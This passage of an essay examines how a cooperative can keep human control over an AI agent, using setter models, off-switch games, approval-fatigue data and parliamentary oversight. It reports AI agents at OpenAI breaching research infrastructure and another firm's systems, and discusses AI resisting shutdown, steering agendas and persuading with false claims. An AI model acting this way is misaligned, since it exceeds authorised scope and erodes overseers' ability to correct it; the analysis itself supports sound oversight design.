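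No such list can cover everything control involves. The council will also have to accept some plans it can check only with the help of other AI systems. As Wei Dai noted, an AI that takes only actions its user can understand cannot use a superhuman strategy.

### What AI laboratories do now

The closest working examples come from companies that use AI to develop AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

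OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by type of research work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of that output. This is weaker evidence of human direction than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small units of text a model produces, and a plan that keeps a team busy for months may fit on one page. The agents' output also grew in every category between January and August, including analysis, so researchers may be choosing their next project from results that agents have interpreted.

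Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure does not separate interventions that corrected a mistake from those that settled something the instructions had left open.

Setting the priorities did not keep AI agents within their authorised scope at OpenAI. In July, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had also hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People had kept the power to pause training, but they used it only after the breach.

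Anthropic rates the automation of its research work on a six-level scale. Raj describes the upper levels in *AI is now building AI*. When Anthropic's AI model Claude "collaborates", it does large chunks of work under close human direction. When it "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It did not operate fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The change from "collaborates" to "leads" is roughly a change from narrow instructions to broader ones. However, the scale measures how much of a task Claude carries out, so a person may still have chosen the tasks that Claude led.

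Both companies are reporting on themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that partial delegation can survive against a rival that has dropped human decisions, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and both keep people in charge of direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which efficiency keeps rising while people still set the direction. Anthropic believes it is on this path, but human review of code has already become its bottleneck.

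### Why instructions run out

Better instructions reduce the questions the AI has to ask but cannot eliminate them. Ten aims form 45 pairs, and any pair may conflict. Ranking the aims isn't enough to settle these conflicts, because the AI also needs to know how much of one aim people would give up for another.

Some conflicts appear only once the work is under way. Suppose the AI is planning a new power line and finds that the cheapest route crosses a meadow where a village holds its summer fair. Nobody mentioned the meadow when the council set the budget, because nobody knew the line might cross it. The villagers may not know what they think until they have talked about it.

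In unfamiliar situations, people may have no intention for the AI to discover. For example, the rival's AI might offer to merge the two organisations' control systems for 30 years in return for a share of future savings. If the members have never considered anything like this, the AI could predict how they would vote tomorrow, but the result might depend on who spoke first at the meeting. Competition makes such cases more common because a rival gains from moves its opponents have not planned for, and new technology keeps adding to the moves available.

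One response is for the AI to get into a good position to influence events and ask its user later. Christiano described this as a natural strategy and thought it much better than estimating the user's values and optimising for the estimate. Faced with the rival's offer, the AI could propose a six-month trial that either side can end. But postponing the question works only while people can still make the choice. If the offer expires at midnight and the rival refuses a trial, the AI must either wake the council or guess what it would choose.

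### When the AI should ask

The AI therefore needs a rule for when to interrupt people. It could ask whenever

pL + v > c

where p is the chance that its guess about what people want is wrong, L is the loss if the guess is wrong, v is the process value of people making the choice, and c is the cost of asking, including delay. The product pL is the expected loss from guessing. Asking avoids that loss if people give the right answer.

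Suppose the AI estimates a 10% chance that the village would reject a line across its meadow. Moving the line afterwards would cost 50,000 euros, so the expected loss from guessing is 5,000 euros. Each of the 20,000 members would pay 20 cents to have people decide a case like this, which makes v 4,000 euros. Asking costs 2,000 euros in councillors' time and delayed work until the rival starts bidding for the same construction crews, which makes delay more expensive and raises the cost of asking to 8,000 euros.

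| Cost of asking, c (euros) | Decision if v is left out (ask below 5,000) | Decision if v is included (ask below 9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Ask | Ask |
| 4,000 | Ask | Ask |
| 6,000 | Guess | Ask |
| 8,000 | Guess | Ask |

When asking the members costs 8,000 euros, the cooperative spends 3,000 more than the expected loss it avoids. The members accept this because making the decision themselves is worth 4,000 to them. An organisation that put no value on human decisions would stop asking once the cost passed 5,000, while the cooperative's AI would stop once it passed 9,000.

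The AI estimates p itself, and small errors matter. When asking costs 8,000 euros, the AI should ask if p is above 8%, since (8,000 − 4,000) / 50,000 = 0.08. If it estimates 5% when the true figure is 10%, it will go ahead without asking, and the council may never hear about the case. The council can check for this by borrowing the sampling step from Buterin's design: it takes a random sample of cases in which the AI did not ask and decides them itself, without seeing what the AI chose. If the AI expected to be wrong in 5% of them but the council disagrees with it in 20 out of 200, or 10%, the AI has been too confident.

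People can also give wrong answers. If they would later regret 4% of their decisions about such routes, asking them lowers the chance of a mistake by six percentage points instead of ten. Asking then avoids an expected loss of 3,000 euros and is worth 7,000 euros in total, so the AI should not ask when asking costs 8,000 euros.

The council should include the process value, v, only when people will actually consider the question. A councillor who approves a hundred proposals in an afternoon adds little process value and catches few mistakes. For choices that people would rather not make, v is negative. If v were −4,000 euros here, asking would be worth only 1,000 euros, so the AI should guess even when asking costs 2,000.

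Asking about a kind of case is often better than asking about a single one. If the AI expects ten similar routes across common land, the council could debate the question once and the AI could apply the answer as a standing rule. That could avoid ten expected losses of 5,000 euros each, which would justify several evenings of the council's time.

The AI should use this rule only for gaps that appear during execution, and never for choices that people have reserved for themselves. If it could weigh up whether to consult the members about a merger, a rival could take the decision away from them by making delay harmful enough. The AI should refer reserved choices to people whatever the consequences, and only people should be able to remove a choice from the reserved list. People should also set v, because an AI that could lower it would be deciding how much their choices are worth.

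## Keeping control of which options are put forward

When the AI refers a reserved choice to the council, the council may want to let the AI draw up the options too, because it can cost ten plans in the time a councillor needs to sketch one. Many people who work with AI already do this. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a study of such work, the AI proposed options and a person selected one in 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters, making this the most common arrangement. People made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions, including cases where they had proposed the options themselves.

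*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final choice over what an AI produces does not by itself establish control over the resulting action. Economists studied a similar problem long before AI, asking how much voters lose if they can only accept or refuse what someone else proposes.

### How a proposer gets more than people want

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An official or committee, called the setter, makes one proposal. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed by law, called the reversion point.

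Suppose the cooperative is deciding how much to spend on its ageing depot, in units of 10,000 euros. The council wants to spend 50, but whoever drafts the proposal wants 90. If the council refuses, the depot gets its usual maintenance budget of 20. The council minds overspending as much as underspending. A budget of 20 is 30 units too low, so the council will accept anything up to 80, which is 30 units too high. The proposer therefore asks for 80 and gets it, and the council is no better off than if it had refused, even though it used its veto sensibly.

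A rival can make this worse. Suppose the landlord will lease the site to the rival unless the cooperative commits to rebuilding. If the council refuses, there is no depot and the budget is 0. The council would then accept any budget up to 100, so the proposer gets the full 90. For any reversion point r up to 50, the outcome is the smaller of 90 and 100 − r.

| Budget if the council refuses | Most the council will accept | Budget the proposer gets |
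|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The same thing can happen with several voters. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a sum so high that all three would have preferred to spend less.

The model also casts doubt on rules that make everything lapse unless people renew it. When the US Congress was considering such a rule for federal programmes, Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could strengthen the agencies asking for money, because legislators would rather approve a high budget than let an important programme end. The cooperative could make the same mistake if it let a valley's electricity supply lapse unless the council ratified a new plan, because the council would then ratify almost any plan.

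Competition between proposers can help. If one offers 80, another can win by offering 70, and the first can then offer 60. Any offer other than 50 loses to one closer to 50. This works only if each proposer cares about having its own plan accepted. Two proposers who only want the highest budget have no reason to underbid each other, and may both ask for 80. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to be the setter would bring the outcome all the way to what the median voter wants.

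### What changes if the proposer is an aligned AI

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, calls the structure this model imposes on politics restrictive. The model assumes a single vote in which everyone takes part, a proposer who has its own goal and knows exactly what voters will accept, and voters who know what they are voting on. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, considered uncertain turnout and a series of elections.

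The assumption that the proposer has a separate goal fails for an aligned AI. If the AI wants what the council wants, and knows that this is a budget of 50, it proposes 50. The budget is then right even if nobody else drafts a plan. However, members who wanted to work out for themselves what the depot should be have had only a yes-or-no vote.

An aligned AI can still be wrong about what people want. If it believes the council wants 70, it proposes 70, and the council accepts because it prefers 70 to 20. Every proposal between 20 and 80 passes, so approval is very weak evidence that the AI has understood what the council wants. An AI that learns from approvals would count 70 as a success and might propose something similar next time.

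The direction of the errors matters too. If errors of 20 units are too high as often as too low, they roughly cancel out over many decisions, at least in the total budget. But if training biases the AI towards larger projects, ten decisions could cost the cooperative 2 million euros more than its members wanted. The AI may also misunderstand which options are open. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that can misread the menu a person is choosing from, and works out when its recommendations will be feasible and match the person's preferences. An AI that shares the council's preferences could still recommend a site that was sold last week.

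The problem may be worse when the proposer is an AI. A human proposer who is unsure what voters will accept has a reason to ask for less than the limit, whereas an AI that predicts votes well can ask for the most they will accept. The model assumes that the law fixes the reversion point, but an AI that runs daily operations can change it. If the AI postpones repairs to the old depot, even for good reasons, refusing the new one becomes more expensive.

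### Why several votes may not help

A council that votes on one revision after another can reject any change it dislikes, but it may not be better protected as a result. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows why, using a model in which an agenda setter makes proposals over a fixed number of rounds and the winner of each vote becomes the default in the next.

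They give an example with four policies. The setter likes W best, then X, Y and Z, and the initial default is Z. With three voters, the preferences could be:

- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

Two of the three voters prefer Y to Z, two prefer X to Y, and two prefer W to X. The setter therefore proposes Y, then X, then W, and wins every vote, even though all three voters would rather have kept Z than moved to W.

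The voters can't protect themselves by looking ahead. If they reject Y in the first round, the setter can use the remaining two rounds to move them from Z to Y and then to X. If they accept Y, the setter uses those two rounds to move them to W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y.

Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter with enough rounds gets her favourite policy from any starting point, provided that for every other policy there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. In their standard model, this condition almost always holds when a decision has at least three dimensions. It also holds when the setter can add side payments and no single voter has a veto. A vote on the depot's budget alone therefore gives the setter less room than a vote on a package that also covers staffing and tariffs. Fixed deadlines also help her, since unlimited reconsideration severely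 constrains her power, according to earlier research the paper cites.

The setter in this model knows which outcome she wants, but an AI that leans towards W could lead the council there without intending to manipulate anyone, by offering a series of revisions that a majority likes each time. The council can protect itself by splitting up packages and by comparing the final version with the original default before it commits. The comparison takes an extra vote, and splitting a good package may leave it without a majority if each part has opponents.

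### When only the AI knows what the options would do

In the setter model, the council at least knows what it is approving. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* models a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. Each may or may not find out what the projects would bring. If the principal finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the agent does, she approves its recommendation, because on average that is better for her than doing nothing. Her expected payoff is

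EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where E is the chance that the principal becomes informed, e is the chance that the agent does, B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the share of that value she expects from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is what her investigation costs. The agent has effective authority with probability (1 − E)e, when it is informed and she is not.

Becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. Suppose B is 100,000 euros and α is 0.9, so that the council and its AI want nearly the same thing. If the AI understands the options half the time (e = 0.5), studying them itself is worth 55,000 euros to the council. If the AI understands them 95% of the time (e = 0.95), this falls to 14,500 euros. As the AI improves, the council therefore has less reason to study the question, and the AI in effect decides more often.

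In the model, the principal also has a reason to hold back. Agents investigate more when they expect their proposals to go through, so giving them more effective authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. That reasoning fits employees better than AI. The council can tell its AI to search thoroughly and still overrule it, so the council has less need to give up control to get good proposals.

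B covers only the project's results. For a reserved choice, the council should add the process value, as in the rule for when the AI should ask. If the process value is 20,000 euros, finding out is worth 34,500 euros even with the better AI, which may justify an evening's work that the results alone would not.

Even an uninformed council may know that some projects the AI might favour would be harmful. It can then withhold approval until the AI supplies evidence ruling them out. This works only for evidence the council can check, such as a builder's quote or a signed lease. The council should ask for the same kind of evidence about the reversion point, which is the budget that would apply if it refused. If the AI mistakenly reports that this budget would be 0 when it would be 20, the council will accept a budget of up to 100 instead of 80.

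### Values built into the advice

Training affects what an AI will recommend, and a group that buys its AI from a developer does not control that training. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) is named after the range of recommendations that a model can be brought to give. Park tested 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted values developers train for, such as safety or honesty, and another that served a business goal. In one, contamination at a food company is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue and monitor.

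Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders, a financial crisis and competitors. He counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the developer's values switched to the business option in most of its answers.

| Model | Cases that could reverse | Cases that did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction and value training | 30 | 20 (66.7%) |
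| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 57 | 5 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 15 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 1 (1.7%) |

The two Llama versions share an architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that the later training made recommendations harder to change. It doesn't show that the change was bad, since most members would welcome an AI that kept recommending a halt to contaminated production. The pressure was also brief, the models were small, and Park measured which option the models recommended, not whether they would list the other option.

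He also calculates how far a model has to move before it no longer favours its initial choice. If it makes that choice with probability p, the minimum distance is

½ ln(1 / [4p(1 − p)])

which is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. The measure depends only on p, so it restates the model's initial lean in other units. It did have some predictive use. The trained Llama model reversed in two of the four dilemmas with the lowest values, and in none of the nine with the highest. The council could run a similar test cheaply by asking its AI a neutral question 50 times. If it gets the same answer every time, a differently worded request probably won't produce another.

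In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. The trained version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Its rankings were about as far from equal treatment as before, so training had mainly changed whom the model favoured. An AI that quietly puts customers ahead of communities might offer a cooperative many plans for cheaper power and few for keeping a village depot.

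Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that people who treat AI advice as neutral may take on its values without noticing. They call for research and say there is too little evidence to tell how widely people delegate their judgement like this. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that people encounter options already described as realistic, responsible or risky, and that the description affects which ones seem worth attempting. For example, a council may never discuss a depot if its briefing calls it "the legacy site".

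### How persuasive an AI adviser can be

Even with a fair list of options, the AI may sway the council by arguing for one of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

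Coaching the debaters narrowed the AI's lead but did not close it. The lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, about 50 words every minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this restriction and about 12 with it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

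Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a council that signs a ten-year lease on the night of the discussion commits itself before the effect has faded.

The experiments differ from council business in important ways. The researchers told the AI to persuade, an instruction that a rival's AI might have but an honest adviser would not. The participants were strangers who chatted alone and had no responsibility for the policy, whereas councillors can question one another and will have to live with the depot. Still, a conscientious adviser also tends to write long, fact-filled messages. The council could limit the AI to two pages per option, with equal space for each, and wait a day before voting. However, a page limit may exclude a fact that matters.

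### Ways to keep the agenda, and what they cost

The easiest precaution is for councillors to write down their own options before they see the AI's. This preserves ideas the AI would have left out and shows how its list differs from theirs. If each of the 15 councillors spends an hour on this, it takes 15 hours in total. Some of the ideas will be impractical, and the council will still need the AI or an engineer to estimate what they would cost, so a mistaken estimate can lead it to reject a good idea.

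Independent proposers cost more because the council has to pay for a second set of plans, which also take time to read. Using AIs from different companies doesn't guarantee that they are independent. In Park's neutral tests, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same side in all 1,000 answers each gave. A second AI with the same lean would give the council more to read but not much more choice. The council might do better to give the second AI a different brief, such as finding the best plan that keeps the depot in the village, or to ask a few members to draft a plan.

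A right to amend is the most direct way to counter the proposer's advantage in the setter model. If the council can change 80 to 50, the proposer gains nothing by asking for 80. But councillors have to know what they want and what 50 would buy. Cutting a building budget that much may leave a workshop without a roof, so each serious amendment needs a new estimate and another reading.

The council can also state the reversion point, or fallback, beforehand and make it bearable. If it rises from 20 to 40, the most a proposer can get falls from 80 to 60. Improving the fallback takes money, perhaps for a longer lease or repairs to the old building, and a comfortable fallback makes it easier to put off a decision the cooperative needs to make. The council should set the fallback itself and forbid the AI to weaken it without permission.

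None of these measures helps with a question that nobody raises. The council could reserve one agenda item in five for proposals from members. Some would be weak, and a well-organised minority might fill those slots with its own concerns. But if every item comes from the AI, members may never discuss what matters most to them, even if they vote on everything.

### The depot decision

Suppose the landlord wants an answer about the depot in eight weeks. The council first pays him 10,000 euros, or one unit, so that the present lease will run for another year if it turns the rebuilding down. Refusing would then leave the maintenance budget of 20 instead of 0. Against a proposer that wanted 90 and asked for as much as the council would accept, the payment would save ten units.

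The councillors then list their own ideas: rebuild, close, patch the roof, or share a new building with the volunteer fire brigade. The AI adds a site beside the motorway and recommends it at a cost of 70. The council pays 4,000 euros for a second company's AI, which also recommends the motorway site, so the council gains little from it. The drivers use a members' agenda item to ask for something nobody had listed, a heated room where villagers can wait out a power cut.

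The AI estimates the shared building at 65. The council asks for the quotes behind that figure, and a councillor who used to be a builder notices that the plan includes two heating systems when the building needs only one. The corrected cost is 50. The council amends the plan to include the drivers' room, which raises the cost to 52. It then compares the amended plan with staying in the old depot and approves the plan.

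All this takes five weeks and about six hours from each councillor. At 40 euros an hour, their combined 90 hours are worth 3,600 euros, so with the two payments the process costs 17,600 euros. The cooperative can afford that for a depot it will use for 30 years, but not for every purchase. And if the landlord had wanted an answer by the next morning, the council could have relied only on what it had prepared in advance, such as a fallback site or a list of options from an earlier meeting.

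## Vetoing and ratifying at a volume people can handle

While the council spent five weeks on one depot, its AI proposed thousands of smaller actions, such as tariff adjustments, supply contracts and changes to the repair schedule. The members want to be able to stop or confirm these too, but they cannot give each one six hours. They need a form of veto or ratification that suits each kind of action, and a way to choose the few cases that people will study.

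### Four forms of control

People can approve an action before it happens, object to it within a fixed period, ratify it afterwards, or order the AI to stop while it is working.

| Form | If nobody responds | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens | Every action waits for a person | Rare, irreversible actions, such as demolishing a depot |
| Window for objection | The action goes ahead | Every action waits until the window closes | Frequent actions that can wait a day or two, such as a new delivery timetable |
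| Ratification afterwards | The AI has to undo the action | People must respond to every case, and undoing costs money | Urgent actions that the AI can undo, such as shutting down a substation |
| Stop order | The work continues | Someone has to keep watch | Long or continuous work, such as clearing trees along a power line |

Approval and ratification both require the council to respond to every case. If it can study 10 cases a week and 30 need its approval, the backlog grows by 20 a week. Objection windows and stop orders let decisions proceed without a response, so the council can keep nominal authority over any number of decisions, including thousands it has never seen.

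No form of veto or ratification works for an action that is both very fast and irreversible, because nobody can read the proposal in time and a refusal afterwards changes nothing. The council has to settle such cases in advance, either by setting a standing rule or by not authorising the AI to take the action. The AI can take fast actions that are easy to reverse, such as daily price changes, as long as people can order it to stop and someone checks a sample later.

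The council can also combine forms, and might approve the plan for a new power line but keep the right to stop work during construction. Stopping is not always safe, though. If the crew has taken down the old line and not yet put up the new one, a stop order leaves the valley without power. The plan should therefore list the points at which work can halt and the consequences of halting at each.

### What a veto is worth

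*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formal argument for a veto. The game has one person, one AI and one possible action. The AI can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The AI is trying to benefit the person but is unsure whether the action would.

Suppose the person always judges correctly. If she lets the AI proceed, the action was good for her, and if she stops it, the action was bad. An AI that wants what is good for her therefore never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better whenever the action might be good and might be bad. Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting at once and switching itself off, is the smaller of

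E(U | U > 0) × P(U > 0) and E(−U | U < 0) × P(U < 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person. These are the expected benefit of the good cases and the expected harm of the bad ones.

An action might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The possible gain adds 6 to its expected value and the possible loss subtracts 4, so waiting for a perfect reviewer, who would veto the action whenever it would cause the loss, gains 4. Waiting for an imperfect reviewer gains less.

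| Reviewer | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Wrong a fifth of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Approves 97% regardless of merit | 97% | 97% | 1.94 |

The last reviewer is slightly worse than having no reviewer, because she blocks good and bad actions at the same rate and the average action is beneficial. A real organisation would also have to pay her salary.

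A reviewer who improves the results of one AI may worsen those of a better one. If the AI's proposals are good with probability p and the reviewer errs with probability e, the expected value is 10(p − e) with her and 10(2p − 1) without her. She helps only if e is below 1 − p, that is, if she is wrong less often than the AI. When the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who errs 20% of the time lowers the expected value from 9 to 7.5.

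That comparison assumes that a bad action loses as much as a good one gains. If a good action still gains 10 but a bad one loses more than 47.5, the same reviewer is worth having again, even though she will block one good action in five. This is a reason to have reviewers check dangerous actions and to correct minor mistakes later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the toddler switch it off. In their formal model, an imperfect person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The model also supports Wei Dai's worry about an AI that resists being switched off, because an AI that is certain what people want, and thinks they may make mistakes, does better by ignoring them. This is another reason to keep obedience to a stop order on the council's list of fixed commitments.

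### When the AI knows more than the reviewer

In the off-switch game, the person knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for this that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely. Each number is the value of running the code, and not running it is worth zero.

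| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person has to decide from the version alone. Code on 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so she refuses it, and code on 2.0 is worth 2, so she approves it. This policy is worth 1 on average. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the payoffs in the four cases are +3, −1, +5 and 0, an average of 7/4. The best joint policy therefore includes some actions that the person has no chance to veto.

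The AI could also include in its request which code it has. She would then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it observes, the other can safely make every decision. Partial communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can mean that the AI defers less often under the best policy. Giving the person more information of her own can have the same effect.

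These results assume a single decision and a rational reviewer with unlimited time, but the cooperative can still use them to improve its approval requests. "Approve the cable contract?" is a poor request if only the AI knows that the supplier is close to bankruptcy, and only the councillors know that members may soon vote to leave the valley where the cable would go. The request should state what the AI knows that would change the answer. Where that would take too long to read, the council may do better to permit a safe class of actions in advance than to keep a veto it would use without knowing all the relevant facts.

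### What people do when an AI keeps asking

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's requests for permission, and announces that an automatic check will replace most of these requests by default. Anthropic sells the tool and says that customers who drop the requests produce more, so it has a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

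The 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that users are inattentive. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 commands are bad. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 970. Someone who refused 30 at random would also approve 970, but would catch only about one of the bad commands. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for routine commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they seem to read some things carefully.

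An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

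The testers were in a test environment and had none of their own work to lose, so people guarding a real system may do better. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the automatic check would block. Still, testers missed most of the commands even though they were obvious threats, which does not fit a model in which people err mainly on trivial matters. In the earlier example, a reviewer who approved every good action and caught 13.6% of the bad ones would raise the expected value only from 2 to 2.54.

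Many users have stopped answering the requests one by one. Nearly half of those active on the command line have written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. People seem to have written them to stop the interruptions, without first deciding what they would allow.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point at which Claude stops.

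Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In effect, people give up approving actions beforehand and rely on being able to stop them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience but 91% of turns still run without interruption. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

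Some interruptions are not vetoes. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could check only some of them.

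People who stop approving each step may still decide what the work is for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed roughly 70% of planning decisions to the user, but only 20% of execution decisions. Partial delegation aims at a similar split. These percentages don't reflect how important each decision was, so the 30% of planning decisions left to Claude could include the most important one.

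### Why reviewers check less as the AI improves

As the AI improves, reviewers have less reason to check its proposals, just as the council had less reason to study the options itself. Suppose a check takes time and effort worth 0.3 to the reviewer and always reveals a bad action, which would cause a loss of 10. Someone who bears that whole loss will sensibly stop checking once the AI errs less than 3% of the time.

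Reviewers usually bear only part of the loss from a bad action. A member of staff who bears a tenth of it stops checking once the AI errs less than 30% of the time. With good actions still worth 10, an AI that errs 35% of the time produces 6.5 per action while she checks, or 6.2 after the cost of checking. If the AI improves and errs 25% of the time, she stops checking, bad actions go through, and the value falls to 5. The better AI leaves the cooperative worse off than before until the error rate drops to 19%, when the value returns to 6.2.

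The cooperative can narrow this gap by holding reviewers accountable for what they approve, or by sending them fewer, more doubtful cases. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) supports the second option. In its model, the AI's request and the person's review each reduce the pair's reward. If the person trusts the AI without looking, the request reduces the reward and brings no benefit. An AI that knows which requests its reviewer will approve without looking should stop sending them, and the council should then decide openly whether those cases need a person.

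### A parliament that rarely says no

Legislatures have for decades held vetoes over more material than they can read. In the United Kingdom, Acts of Parliament let ministers make detailed law, mostly through statutory instruments. The Hansard Society's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard* counted 459 of them in part of the session that began in November 2023, about 18 a week.

Parliament uses three of the four forms of control. According to the Institute for Government, about 75% of this legislation goes through the negative procedure, which is an objection window. The instrument becomes or stays law unless either House votes it down, usually within 40 days. The affirmative procedure requires Parliament's approval. In urgent cases ministers can act first, but the change lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set time, usually 28 or 40 days.

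Parliament very rarely rejects statutory instruments. The House of Commons last annulled a negative instrument in 1979, according to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, and last refused to approve an affirmative one in July 1978, according to UK Parliament's *Statutory instruments commons*. In a 2016 lecture, Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said that one House or the other had rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000, according to Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation*.

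The figure slightly overstates Parliament's passivity because it includes instruments that Acts let ministers make without any parliamentary procedure, which neither House could have rejected. It also leaves out drafts that ministers abandoned because they expected trouble, and a veto can deter ministers without being used. As with the 97% approval rate, the number of refusals does not show how many were deserved.

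There is more direct evidence that members of Parliament struggle to use the power. A motion to annul needs time for debate, and the government controls most of the timetable. According to Parliament's own guide, the official opposition will probably get a debate on such a motion, but an ordinary member probably won't. Fox and Fowler (2021) argue in *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* that the government's control of time undermines scrutiny. Using the veto can also provoke retaliation. After the House of Lords rejected a change to tax credits, the government threatened to reduce the Lords' powers.

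The comparison is imperfect, since a government usually has a majority in the Commons, and some of its own members would have to vote against their party to defeat it. The cooperative's councillors have no such loyalty to an AI, but they could easily have the same problem with the timetable. If the AI or the managers draw up every agenda, the deadline for a veto may pass before the council discusses an objection. To prevent this, the council could let any three councillors suspend an action until the next meeting, and reserve part of each meeting for these cases.

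### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 paper by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways the US Congress can supervise officials, which it calls police patrols and fire alarms. With police patrols, legislators examine a selection of an agency's work themselves, looking for violations. With fire alarms, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy. Legislators then look only where somebody has complained.

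McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Legislators who patrol spend time on decisions that trouble nobody and still miss most of the ones that trouble someone. Alarms shift much of the searching to the people affected, who know more about their own case. Legislators who seem to neglect oversight may therefore prefer a kind that takes less of their time.

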